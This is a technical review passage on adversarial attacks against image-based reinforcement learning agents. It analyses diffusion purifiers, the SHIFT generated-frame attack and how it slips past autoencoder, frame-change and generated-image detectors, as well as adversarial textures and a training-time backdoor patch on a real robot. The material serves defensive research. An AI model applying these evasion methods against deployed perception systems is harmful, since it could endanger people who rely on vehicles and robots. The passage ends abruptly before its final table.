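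The formula for a perfect purifier explains why the larger attack fails and the smaller one succeeds. Compare the true frame with a frame that differs only in the position of the ball, and suppose that both are equally common. Wherever the two frames agree, a changed pixel is equally far from both, so it cancels out of the comparison. Only the eight ball pixels count. An attack of 15/255 can push each of them 0.059 towards its false value, which leaves it 0.541 short. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the true frame is then still favoured by a factor of

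$$\exp\!\left(\frac{8\,(0.541^2 - 0.059^2)}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right) \approx e^{28.9} \approx 4 \times 10^{12}.$$

Sending the frame with the moved ball favours the false frame over the true one by a factor of $e^{2.88/0.08} = e^{36}$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$. When the attacker instead perturbs all 7,056 pixels, nearly all of the perturbation does nothing to favour the false frame.

The known guarantees don't exclude this failure. DiffSmooth improves the distance bound of Nie and colleagues by starting the reverse process directly from the received image, which halves one of the noise terms. The new bound, like the older one, still includes the full size of the attack, so a purifier that returned the frame with the moved ball unchanged would satisfy it.

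Guarantees about the final decision are limited instead by the distance between frames that require different actions. DiffSmooth certifies its decision on 20% of CIFAR-10 images against every change of Euclidean size up to 2.25. No policy that plays Pong well could have a guarantee that large for every frame. If two frames 1.70 apart require different actions, the regions in which the policy provably keeps its choice can't overlap, so at least one of them has a radius of 0.85 or less.

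Measures designed to match human perception have a similar weakness. In the Freeway tests described in the next section, some of the false frames that Sun and colleagues generated were, by such a measure, more similar to the true frames than PGD's were at 1/255, but they lowered DP-DQN's score more.

### When no function of the frame can help

The bell curve in the formula represents an assumption that the attacker creates the received frame by adding random noise to the true one. *NAPPure* (2025) points out that earlier purification methods do not account for how an attacker produces an image. If a designer knew that the attacker always shows a high ball as low and a low ball as high, they could build a purifier that reverses the change, but an attacker who learned of this would stop making it.

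An argument that doesn't depend on diffusion covers every possible purifier. Suppose that the right action is "up" in the true frame $A$ and "down" in the true frame $B$, and that each occurs half of the time. In both cases, the attacker sends the same frame $C$. Whatever the defence does, it can use only $C$ and perhaps some random draws, so it chooses "up" with the same probability $q$ in both cases. If the right action earns one point, the expected score is

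$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No value of $q$ gives a better result. A larger network or more training data can't change this, because $C$ contains no information about which frame was the true one.

The agent can guarantee this 0.5 by tossing a coin, but an agent that trusts what it sees may do worse. If the attacker always swaps $A$ and $B$, a trusting agent is wrong every time and scores 0. Zhang and colleagues proved that in some environments no deterministic policy can match a certain random one in every state. An ordinary DQN behind a purifier still trusts what it sees, and the purifier returns both $A$ and $B$ nearly unchanged.

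If the two true frames are not equally common, the best score is the probability of the more common one. The best action also depends on the penalty for each mistake. Suppose that the penalty is 1 for braking unnecessarily and 100 for hitting a pedestrian, that 2% of crossings have a pedestrian, and that the attacker always shows an empty crossing. The average penalty is 2 for driving on and 0.98 for braking, so the best an agent can do is brake at every crossing. DP-DQN's worst-case rule would rarely lead to this behaviour, because hardly any of its candidates would show a pedestrian.

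### The assumptions, and what would break them

The argument requires an attacker who can make two different situations look the same. Under a per-pixel budget $\varepsilon$, this is possible only if the two true frames differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at every pixel, in which case the attacker can send a frame halfway between them. Hiding the ball in Pong, which has a contrast of 153 grey levels, would require a budget of at least 77/255. A budget of 15/255 can completely hide only objects within 30 grey levels of their background, which might include a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk.

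Many defences still rely on a per-pixel limit on the attacker. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lets its attacker choose only frames within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and its agent knows $\varepsilon$ or an upper bound on it during training. Zhang and colleagues say the permitted frames are usually neighbours of the true one, so that what the agent sees is still meaningful even if it is inaccurate. A frame with the ball in the wrong place is also meaningful, so this reasoning supports some limit on the attacker but not a per-pixel one.

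The argument also assumes that the agent relies only on the current frame. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) give a small example in which memory helps. Two states have opposite rewards, and the attacker can show either as the other. A third state, which the attacker can't disguise, always leads to the first, so an agent that has just seen the third state knows it is now in the first, whatever the attacker shows it. When they add a fourth state, the attacker can make the agent less certain of this, so they expect the attacker to misreport the state more often.

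Zhang and colleagues showed that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state, and Kaplowitz and colleagues later proved the same for policies that use the whole history. But if the probabilities of the starting states are known, a best policy against the worst attacker does exist. Their algorithm approximates it for small games and for stretches of Freeway up to 12 steps long.

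A history of frames helps only if at least part of it is trustworthy. If the attacker has replaced every frame and can send the same sequence in both situations, the argument applies again, with the whole sequence in place of $C$. Sun and colleagues note that access to a single true frame can expose an invented sequence, if it comes before the harm is done. The argument would also fail if the agent had a second sensor that the attacker couldn't tamper with, because its readings could differ between $A$ and $B$ even when the frames do not.

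### An early warning from a grid world

Sun and Zheng foresaw the problem in March 2024, in the paper that introduced DP-DQN. Besides the Atari games, they used a "continuous Gridworld", a 10 × 10 map with walls, a pot of gold that adds 200 points and a bomb that deducts 50. The agent moves half a unit at a time in one of eight directions and loses a point per step. It observes only its own two coordinates, not an image, and the attacker can shift them by up to 0.1 or 0.5.

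The agent could be at almost any pair of coordinates on this map. Sun and Zheng observed that the perturbed and true states had very similar distributions, which makes it difficult for a diffusion model to learn to turn perturbed states back into true ones. They therefore expected DP-DQN to work less well there than BP-DQN, their history-based method, but they reported no test of DP-DQN on the map.

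A perfect purifier returns an average of the possible clean positions, weighted by $p_{\text{clean}}$ and by a bell curve centred on the received position. Over open floor, $p_{\text{clean}}$ changes little from one point to the next, so the average stays close to the received position. If the agent is at (3.0, 4.0) and receives (3.5, 4.0), the purifier returns about (3.5, 4.0). It could correct only a position inside a wall. Changing the Gridworld's two coordinates usually gives another possible state, unlike random changes to a Pong frame, which nearly always give an impossible one.

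With shifts of up to 0.5, PGD reduced an ordinary DQN's average score from 156.5 to −53, while BP-DQN still scored 176. The DQN's scores had a standard deviation of around 90, but the gap is far larger than chance would explain over ten games. The attacker moved the reported position by no more than about the length of one step, so even a strict budget permits false states that look genuine in this environment.

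For image-based games, Sun and Zheng suggested developing attacks that change the content of the frame, and countering them by combining purification with history. Sun and colleagues published such an attack in November 2025.

### Valid, realistic and semantics-changing frames

To describe these attacks precisely, Sun and colleagues define three properties. Validity, as used so far, means belonging to the set

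$$S^* = \{\, s : d_\pi(s) > 0 \text{ for some policy } \pi \,\},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits $s$ in the long run. Since some valid frames never occur in a purifier's training games, an attacker who wants to get past it should choose a false frame that is common as well as valid.

A frame is realistic if it lies within a chosen distance $\delta$ of a valid one:

$$\min_{s' \in S^*} \|\tilde{s} - s'\|_2 \le \delta.$$

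The margin allows for generated images that are slightly imperfect. The set $D(\tilde{s})$ contains the valid frame nearest to $\tilde{s}$, including any ties. The perturbed frame is semantically different from the true frame $s$ if $D(\tilde{s})$ contains any frame other than $s$.

The table applies these definitions to Pong, with an invented margin of $\delta = 0.5$ and pixel attacks that use their full budget.

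| Received frame | Valid | Realistic | Semantics-changing | Different action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack at 1/255 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pixel attack at 15/255 | No | No | No | No |
| Ball moved from above the agent's paddle to below it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent's paddle moved by one pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Whole frame shifted by one pixel | No | No | Yes | Rarely |

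The definition of a semantics-changing frame is looser than the everyday idea of a change in meaning. It doesn't depend on actions or rewards, so a false score or a slightly displaced opponent counts as much as a missing ball. A content-changing attack is defined more strictly and must change decision-relevant content. For a Q-network, this could mean that the best action in the nearest valid frame differs from the best action in the true one.

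The last row of the table conflicts with Sun and colleagues' description of shifted frames. They say that shifts and rotations barely change a frame's meaning under their definition, because the ball keeps its position relative to the paddles. But Pong's background never moves, so the valid frame nearest to a shifted one has the background in its usual place and the ball one pixel from its true position. Read literally, the definition counts this as a semantic change, though usually a harmless one.

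Nobody can list all the valid frames of a game, let alone of a street, so Sun and colleagues approximate realism with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder trains only on clean frames, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. They treat a small rebuilding error as a sign that a frame is realistic. But the error measures how closely a frame resembles the training frames, so a real but unfamiliar scene can have a larger error than a well-made false one.

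## Experiments with generated false frames

Sun and colleagues presented their content-changing attack, SHIFT (Stealthy History-Aligned Diffusion Attack), at NeurIPS 2025. It is so far the main test of how purifiers perform on realistic false frames.

### How SHIFT produces a false frame

SHIFT uses the same kind of model that a history-conditioned purifier uses. The attacker trains a diffusion model on recordings of unattacked play to generate a likely next frame from the last four frames and actions. By itself, this model produces frames very close to the true ones. In Freeway, they were closer than those from a PGD attack with a small budget.

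Such frames would not mislead the agent, so SHIFT steers the model while it denoises, towards frames on which the agent picks an action with a low value in the true situation. In simplified form, it draws the false frame $\tilde{s}$ with a probability of

$$p(\tilde{s} \mid \text{history, harm}) \;\propto\; p(\tilde{s} \mid \text{history}) \times h(\tilde{s}),$$

where $h$ is larger the worse the agent's choice would be. Suppose the model gives a 2% probability to a Freeway frame with an extra car in front of the chicken, and 98% to the same frame without it. If the steering favours the extra car by a factor of 200, the car appears in $4/4.98$, or about 80%, of the generated frames. A frame full of pixel noise might mislead the agent just as well, but the model gives it a probability of practically zero, and multiplying that by 200 changes nothing.

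In Sun and colleagues' tests, stronger steering changed more of the agent's actions but made the frames less realistic, as measured by the reconstruction error of the autoencoder from the previous section. SHIFT therefore also uses the autoencoder to keep each frame close to images it can reconstruct accurately.

The attack has two forms, which differ in the history they give the model. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so its frames stay close to the true scene and change one element. In the driving example, the pedestrian vanishes from the crossing. In Freeway, an extra car appears and the chicken slows down. SHIFT-I uses the frames the agent has already received, most of them false, so it continues an imaginary sequence. In Freeway, its frames show a clear road ahead, and the chicken walks into a real car.

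Sun and colleagues describe SHIFT as policy-agnostic. The attacker can train the model without knowing the agent's policy, so one model per game works against any agent. The steering still needs the agent's policy and Q-values during the attack. The published procedure lists both as inputs but not the purifier, so the steering was probably not calculated through the purifier. If so, an attacker who included it might lower the scores reported below even further.

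### Scores in games and a driving simulator

The tests covered four Atari games (Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner), the shooting game Doom, and city traffic in the AirSim driving simulator. All frames were greyscale and 84 × 84 pixels, and each score is an average over ten runs. The table gives the results for an undefended DQN and the two diffusion defences. "Quarter" means the attacker steered at most 25% of the frames.

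| Environment (DQN without attack) | Agent | SHIFT-O, all | SHIFT-O, quarter | SHIFT-I, all | SHIFT-I, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (21.0) | DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Freeway (34.1) | DQN | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| | DP-DQN | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| | DMBP | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
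| Doom (75.4) | DQN | −354.0 | 55.0 | −318.0 | −326.0 |
| | DP-DQN | −116.4 | 64.0 | −303.0 | −252.0 |
| | DMBP | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 | −256.2 |
| AirSim (40.3) | DQN | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| | DP-DQN | 18.8 | 17.8 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| | DMBP | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

Against SHIFT-I, purification gave almost no protection outside Freeway. In AirSim, for example, DMBP scored the same as no defence when the attacker steered every frame. One would expect this if the false frames look like ordinary ones and the history DMBP relies on is also false.

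The purifiers did better against SHIFT-O. When SHIFT-O steered every frame, they roughly doubled the undefended score in AirSim and raised it from 1.2 to about 22 in Freeway. In Pong, SHIFT-O changed 90.0% of an undefended DQN's actions but 47.3% of those taken with DMBP. A purifier should leave a perfectly realistic false frame alone, so some of SHIFT-O's effect on the undefended network probably came from small details that happened to change its output, as in a pixel attack. DMBP may also have detected that an object had jumped, because it compares the frame with earlier ones. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The agent with DMBP still took enough wrong actions to lose by about 21 points to 7.

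Doom scores vary widely from game to game. DP-DQN averages −116.4 under SHIFT-O with a standard deviation of 173.2, roughly what would result if half the games ended near 70 and half near −300. A score near −300 probably means that the agent ran out of time without hitting its target. DMBP averages −184.8 with a standard deviation of 231.7, which over ten runs gives a standard error of about 73. The attack clearly does great harm in Doom, but ten runs are too few to tell which purifier withstands it better.

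In BankHeist, an undefended DQN scores 680 without an attack. With SHIFT-O applied to every frame, DP-DQN scored 15 and DMBP scored 20, and both scored 0 under SHIFT-I. In RoadRunner, the undefended DQN scores 13,500 without an attack. DP-DQN scored 220 and DMBP scored 240 under SHIFT-O, and both again scored 0 under SHIFT-I. When SHIFT-O was applied to only a quarter of the frames, DP-DQN scored 3,900 and DMBP scored 4,300.

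These falls are hard to attribute, because each starting score is that of the undefended DQN. A purifier can lower the score even without an attack, as DP-DQN does in Freeway. For AirSim, BankHeist and RoadRunner, Sun and colleagues report neither an unattacked score for the purified agents nor a score under a pixel attack. It is therefore unclear whether the purifiers worked well in these environments before SHIFT was used against them.

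The Highway simulation offers a cleaner comparison, since DMBP itself lowers a PPO policy's score only slightly there and recovered 68% of the score lost to the MAD pixel attack. With the same policy and SHIFT-O applied to every frame, DMBP raised the score from 2.0 to 4.4, recovering only 11% of the loss. Under SHIFT-I, the score rose from 0.8 to 2.5.

Sun and colleagues write that SHIFT can break all known defences and lower reward by more than 50% in various environments. The strongest settings usually do lower reward that much, and in Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner they lower it by far more. But SHIFT-O applied to every frame lowers DMBP's score by only 35% in Freeway and 48% in AirSim, even when measured from the undefended agent's higher starting score. When applied to a quarter of the frames, it lowers DMBP's score by 9% in Freeway and 13% in Doom.

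### How often the attacker has to act

SHIFT steers a frame only when the gap between the best and worst action is large compared with earlier frames, as in Pong when the ball nears the paddle. With 15% of frames steered, SHIFT-O reduced DMBP's Pong score from 21 to −0.6, close to an even game. The score fell to −9.8 at 25%, −12.6 at 50% and −14.0 at 100%, so steering a well-timed 15% of frames was enough to cause most of the drop.

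Other environments were less sensitive. At 15%, DMBP scored 31.6 in Freeway and 71.4 in Doom, both close to normal, and 28.1 in AirSim. With SHIFT-O applied to a quarter of the frames in Pong, a PPO policy scored 1.6 behind DMBP and −20.6 unprotected. A purifier can therefore be useful against an attacker who leaves true frames between the altered ones.

The percentages mean something different for SHIFT-I. Between steered frames, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frame, but SHIFT-I continues its imaginary sequence without steering it. An agent under SHIFT-I "at 15%" may therefore see no true frames once the sequence has begun.

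In Freeway, SHIFT-I did less harm to DMBP when it steered more of the frames. DMBP scored 13.8 with 15% of frames steered, 14.6 at both 25% and 50%, and 19.2 at 100%. Showing the agent a road that no longer matches the real one is apparently damaging enough without steering. Steering can even weaken the attack, because it targets the worst immediate action without planning ahead. The lowest setting tested was 15%, so the results don't show how much steering contributes compared with none.

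### Freeway and the value of seeing

Freeway is the best game for judging how much harm a false frame does, because an agent can score well without using the frames. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) reports that a random policy almost never gets the chicken across because cars keep knocking it back, but a policy that heavily favours "up" solves this problem. *Atari-5* (2022) lists Freeway scores of 0.01 for random play and 29.6 for an average human.

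In Freeway, an agent that always moves forward does far better than random play. WocaR-DQN earned 21.6 that way in the 2024 tests described earlier. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the standard Atari test platform, also reports scores for simple baselines, including one that repeats a single fixed action. Papers With Code 2's *Best Baseline* lists the paper's highest baseline score in Freeway as 22.5. Settings differ between papers, but an agent that ignores the screen scores about 21 or 22.

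The next table compares attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. The "actions changed" column shows how often the agent's action differed from the one it would have taken on the true frame. The last four columns measure how conspicuous the frames are.

| Attack | Score | Actions changed | Autoencoder error | Movement between frames | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.9972 | 0.0018 |
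| PGD 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.7461 | 0.1669 |
| PA-AD 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 1.34 | 0.5891 | 0.2368 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.8237 | 0.0351 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.9990 | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.9904 | 0.0175 |

Under all the pixel attacks, DP-DQN plays about as well as the average human. Under SHIFT-O, it scores 21.8 with a standard error of 1.0, which is indistinguishable from a blind agent's score. The agent still reacts to the screen, but on balance this no longer improves its score.

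Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN would have scored about twice as much with the screen switched off. When SHIFT-I steered only a quarter of the frames, DP-DQN's score fell to 7.4, and it would have scored nearly three times as much without the screen. WocaR-DQN, which mostly ignores the cars, scored 20.2 and 20.8 in the same two tests, so an agent that relies less on its input outperformed the purified ones. This advantage depends on the game. Driving straight on is a poor strategy in AirSim's city traffic, where WocaR-DQN scored only about 5 when the attacker steered every frame.

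DMBP also did better than DP-DQN under SHIFT-I, with 19.2 against 10.6, possibly because DP-DQN's caution makes the chicken more likely to wait for cars that aren't there.

SHIFT-O changed fewer actions than the one-degree rotation but lowered the agent's score more. The agent scored about 30 under the weakest pixel attacks, roughly three points less under the rotation and eight less under SHIFT-O. The drop is larger under SHIFT-O because it causes mistakes when the choice of action matters, rather than more or less at random as the rotation does.

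### How realistic the false frames are

The autoencoder error is about 1.0 for both forms of SHIFT, lower than for any other attack in the table. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that SHIFT's frames are the most realistic. But SHIFT adjusts each frame to reduce this error, so the measure is biased in its favour.

The figure may be too low. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a 1/255 attack moves a frame by at most 0.33, yet PGD's frames at that budget have an error of 3.45. Unless slight noise greatly increases the autoencoder's error, the true frames must have an error not far below 3.45. The autoencoder would then reconstruct SHIFT's frames more accurately than real ones.

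SSIM (structural similarity) and LPIPS (a distance between neural-network features) compare the received frame with the true one. High SSIM and low LPIPS mean the two look alike. SHIFT-O scores best on both, ahead of even the 1/255 attacks. Its LPIPS averages 0.0008 with a larger standard deviation, 0.0014, which suggests that most of its frames are nearly identical to the true ones and a few differ more. SHIFT-I's LPIPS is about ten times that of PGD at 1/255, because its imaginary sequence drifts from the real one.

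As with pixel distance, a good score averaged over the whole frame doesn't mean that the content is intact.

### The proposed trilemma

From these results, Sun and colleagues propose a "fundamental trilemma". An attacker might want a false frame to change the content, to follow plausibly from what the agent has already seen, and to stay close to the truth. They call the last property trajectory faithfulness and define it by the total distance between the last $k$ received frames $o_i$ and the true frames $s_i$:

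$$\sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1} \|o_i - s_i\|_2 \le \delta_2.$$

According to the paper, existing attacks achieve only two of the three properties. Weak pixel attacks are plausible and faithful but don't change the content. SHIFT-O changes the content and is faithful, but its objects appear and vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I changes the content and is self-consistent, but it doesn't stay faithful to the true scene.

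The reasoning about each attack is sound, but the measurements only partly support it. The "movement between frames" column tests plausibility. It gives the Wasserstein distance, in thousandths, which is how far brightness has to move to turn one received frame into the next. SHIFT-O scores 0.89 and SHIFT-I 0.84, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2, so the data do not show SHIFT-O's supposed weakness. By these numbers, SHIFT-O changes the content, is the most faithful attack and is about as smooth as the others. The measure is probably too coarse, since the normal movement of all the cars in Freeway can hide the sudden appearance of one more.

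The definitions don't rule out an attack with all three properties either. Suppose a new ball in Pong can start upwards or downwards, and the attacker shows it going the wrong way and then keeps it on a consistent path. The agent has seen nothing that contradicts this ball. Its position is false, and each frame differs from the true one in only eight pixels, a distance of about 1.7. SHIFT-O produces the same distance when it moves the ball, and Sun and colleagues count that change as faithful. The opponent's paddle would soon reveal the attack by following the real ball, unless the attacker moved the paddle too, but the attacker may need only a few frames.

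The trilemma usefully describes existing attacks, but a defender shouldn't rely on it to hold for new ones. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an attack could better satisfy all three properties.

### What the attacker needs

Like most work in the field, SHIFT assumes an attacker who sees every true frame and knows the whole defence. It also assumes the attacker can rewrite the whole image, whereas pixel attacks limit how much each pixel can change. Dropping that limit is reasonable, because real attackers aren't physically bound by it. However, someone who can replace every image on its way to a car's computer has already broken deep into the system and may have simpler ways to cause a crash.

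Such an attacker could also replay a recording. Footage of an empty crossing from an hour earlier consists entirely of genuine frames, so it contains nothing for a purifier to remove. A replay wouldn't respond to the agent's actions, whereas SHIFT-I does at least partly. Sun and colleagues didn't include a replay in their comparisons, so it isn't clear how much the diffusion model improves on this method, which needs far less computation.

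Speed is another obstacle. SHIFT needs about 0.2 seconds per frame. Sun and colleagues consider this feasible for real-time use, but an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second would make about three in that time. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, so the false view would lag noticeably behind the vehicle. Faster hardware could solve this problem, and an attacker who prepares false content in advance avoids it.

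The small greyscale frames also make the attacker's job easier. At 84 × 84 pixels, a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels, and a crude fake is hard to spot. Real cars have colour cameras with far higher resolution, often several with overlapping views, and an attacker would have to falsify all the views consistently.

No independent replication of SHIFT seems to have appeared by December 2026, although its code is public. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) cites it as related work on realistic perturbations but studies how to attack a trained policy while controlling the loss of return. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, a follow-up on pessimistic agents by a team including two of SHIFT's creators, explicitly excludes diffusion attacks from the threats it considers. The scores in this section therefore come from one team's implementation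 of both the attack and its tests.

### Attacks through objects in the scene

An attacker who can't access the camera's data can put something in front of the camera. Research in 2026 has moved toward this kind of attack, mostly with robot policies that take images and a written instruction as input.

In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), the attacker still edits the images in software, but inserts the same prepared patch into every frame instead of generating a new picture each time. The patch is meant to steer the robot towards behaviour the attacker chooses, and the attacker can switch it off to let the robot resume its task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker has no access to the data and can only place one patch in the robot's field of view, using a diffusion model to make the patch look natural.

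*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) searches for natural-looking textures, such as a tablecloth pattern, that make a simulated robot fail. A diffusion model generates candidate textures, and trial runs show which ones disrupt the task. The best textures caused failure in 57.9% of the attempts that the robot completed when a plain colour filled the same area, compared with 44.7% for conspicuous patches from the best earlier method and 19.7% for unoptimised natural textures. The best textures reduced the overall share of tasks completed from 84.2% to 40.0%.

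The effect varied widely, from one policy failing on all 18 attempts in one group of tasks to another failing on only 20.7% of attempts in a different group. When Xia and colleagues chose a texture on five tasks and tested it on five others, the failure rate was 34.7%, only five percentage points above the best competitor. All the textures occupied the same upper-left region of the image, which the simulator controlled, so the tests provide little evidence of how well a real tablecloth would work under changing light and camera angles.

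Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the most physical test, in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*. They laid small printed patches on the floor in front of a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and made it turn, stop or drive into obstacles in 83.5% of trials, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method. The robot also had a laser scanner, which the attacker couldn't influence. But the attacker had tampered with the policy's training by inserting such patches into 5% of the steps, so that the robot learned to respond to them. This makes the attack easier than one that begins only after training. Without a patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for an untampered policy.

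These experiments don't show how well a purifier would work, because Xia and colleagues tested none and the policy in Huang and colleagues' main comparison received unpurified images. The results would probably be mixed. A conspicuous patch differs strongly from anything in clean recordings, so a purifier might blur it or replace it with ordinary floor, though a patch is large enough to survive light noise. A natural texture is harder to handle because the tablecloth is really in the scene, so a perfect purifier would return the camera's image unchanged. A purifier could help only by replacing the tablecloth with a more familiar one, and a purifier that readily does this may also erase unfamiliar objects that the robot needs to see.

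*RECLAIM* (2026), which defends robot policies against patches, raises a similar concern about earlier methods that find and remove suspicious parts of an image. Their developers measured how well a network could then recognise the picture and how precisely the method located the patch, neither of which shows whether the cleaned image still contains what the robot needs for its next action. Looking for the regions that the policy responds to most strongly doesn't solve the problem, because the robot's arm, its gripper and the object it is about to grasp can also cause strong responses. *RECLAIM* suggests using the robot's known geometry to help interpret these regions.

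## Detecting false frames, and other protections

An agent that can't recover the true frame may still notice that the frame it received is false. It can also keep track of which situations are possible, give the policy less detail for an attacker to exploit, or consult a second sensor. In this report, only detection has results against SHIFT's false frames. The other methods with results were tested in simulations where the agent receives a short list of numbers instead of an image.

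### Checking frames and the changes between them

The autoencoder from the previous sections can serve as an alarm that goes off when its error on a received frame exceeds a threshold.

Sun and colleagues also tried two alarms based on the change from one received frame to the next, measured by the Wasserstein distance as in the previous section. The first goes off when three changes in a row exceed a limit, which is the median change in clean play plus five times the median absolute deviation (MAD, unrelated to the MAD attack described earlier). Suppose the changes in clean play, in thousandths, are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4. Their median is 0.8. Their distances from it are 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6, with a median of 0.1, so the limit is 1.3.

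The second alarm, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up smaller excesses over time. In its usual form it keeps a running total,

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + d_t - 1.5),$$

where $d_t$ is how far the latest change exceeds its normal size, and it goes off when $C_t$ passes 3. The values 1.5 and 3 are the settings of Sun and colleagues. A steady excess of 2 adds 0.5 per step and triggers the alarm at the seventh step, while a steady excess of 1.4 never does.

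The table shows the results in Freeway, where the two alarms always agreed.

| Attack | Autoencoder error | MAD and CUSUM alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PGD 1/255 | 3.45 | Silent |
| PGD 15/255 | 4.36 | Triggered |
| MinBest 1/255 | 3.45 | Triggered |
| MinBest 15/255 | 5.35 | Triggered |
| PA-AD 1/255 | 3.47 | Silent |
| PA-AD 15/255 | 6.06 | Triggered |
| Rotation by one degree | 6.41 | Silent |
| Shift by one pixel | 9.32 | Silent |
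| SHIFT-O | 1.02 | Silent |
| SHIFT-I | 1.05 | Silent |

The checks complement each other on ordinary attacks. For example, a rotated or shifted game moves as smoothly as a normal one, so the checks for sudden change miss it, but the autoencoder check detects it because the autoencoder reconstructs its frames poorly. SHIFT, however, evades all three checks.

SHIFT optimises its frames against this autoencoder, so a defender could train a separate one and keep it secret. A defender could also flag frames with unusually low reconstruction error. Real frames probably have a higher error than SHIFT's, so this check could catch the attack as published. An attacker who learned of the check would only have to aim for a normal error instead of the smallest possible one.

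The MAD alarm needs three unusual changes in a row, so it misses a pedestrian who vanishes in one frame and stays away. SHIFT-I could replace the entire scene in a single step without triggering it. CUSUM can react to one large jump, but a missing object is a small change when the measure covers the whole frame. Tracking individual objects would be more sensitive, because it could catch impossible changes such as a ball in Pong crossing half the screen between two frames or a car in Freeway appearing in the middle of the road. Sun and colleagues accept that an agent with enough knowledge of its environment might notice SHIFT-O's abrupt changes, but they think this would be difficult in complex scenes.

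The published results give only a yes or no for each entry, but a defender would also need to know how often the alarms go off in clean play. A defender would also need results for SHIFT at less than full strength, which the tests don't cover. When SHIFT-O steers a quarter of the frames, it switches between true and false views, and each switch is another jump that an alarm could detect.

### Recognising generated images

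DIRE (diffusion reconstruction error) is a general method for telling generated images from real ones. It adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the result with the original. A diffusion-generated image tends to return almost unchanged because it is already close to what such models produce, while a real image usually changes more.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on these differences, using real game frames and frames from a diffusion model without any steering. It flagged the following shares of frames as generated:

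| Game | Unsteered generated frames | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.63% | 3.19% | 3.56% |
| Freeway | 95.46% | 4.15% | 4.72% |

Steering may push SHIFT's frames away from what the diffusion model would produce on its own, so that they change more under DIRE, as real frames do.

The classifier never trained on SHIFT's steered frames, so the test shows that a detector for one kind of generated frame fails on another. It doesn't show that SHIFT's frames are indistinguishable from real ones. Sun and colleagues call their test an initial investigation and report no results from training on steered frames, which is an obvious next step. The autoencoder measurements suggest that a detector might succeed by combining autoencoder error with DIRE. SHIFT's frames have a very low autoencoder error, apparently unlike real frames, and a high DIRE, unlike ordinary generated frames.

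Even a weak detector can be useful if it rarely flags real frames. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second receives 150 frames in ten seconds. If the detector flags 4.7% of false frames and 1% of real ones, it will flag about seven of those 150 under attack and one or two otherwise, a noticeable difference. If it also flags 4.7% of real frames, the count will be about the same with or without an attack. Sun and colleagues don't report the rate for real frames. Ten seconds may also be too long, since a car can reach the crossing in less.

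Attackers could also target a new detector. SHIFT already steers its frames to satisfy an autoencoder, and could do the same for any detector whose gradient the attacker can calculate. Sun and colleagues note that their definition of a history-consistent frame can include whatever detector the agent uses. Detectors of generated images can't help against a replayed recording or a patterned tablecloth, because the camera's images are genuine in both cases.

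### Tracking where the agent could be

BP-DQN (belief-enriched pessimistic deep Q-network), which Sun and Zheng introduced alongside DP-DQN, tries to narrow down the true state instead of judging whether the received one is false. It keeps a belief set $M_t$ of the states the agent could be in and updates it in two steps:

$$M'_t = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t \,\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = M'_t \cap B_\varepsilon(\tilde{s}_{t+1}).$$

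The first step collects every state the agent could have reached from the old set by taking its last action. The second keeps only those within the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ of the newly received state.

On the Gridworld map, the agent moves 0.5 per step along a coordinate. If the attacker's budget is also 0.5 and the agent receives a coordinate of 3.5, its true position lies between 3.0 and 4.0. The agent moves right, which shifts the range to between 3.5 and 4.5. It then receives 3.7, which allows positions between 3.2 and 4.2. Only positions between 3.5 and 4.2 satisfy both conditions, so the range is now 0.7 wide instead of 1.0. The true position always stays within the range as long as the attacker keeps to the budget and the agent's model of the map is right.

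The exact update is practical only when a program can list or describe all the states. For the continuous map, BP-DQN approximates this update with a particle filter, which tracks many candidate states, moves each one according to the agent's action, and gives more weight to those that fit the new observation. A recurrent neural network does this with 30 candidates. The agent then chooses the action whose worst-case value across all 30 is highest, as DP-DQN does with its four purified frames.

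The average Gridworld scores at a budget of 0.5 were as follows.

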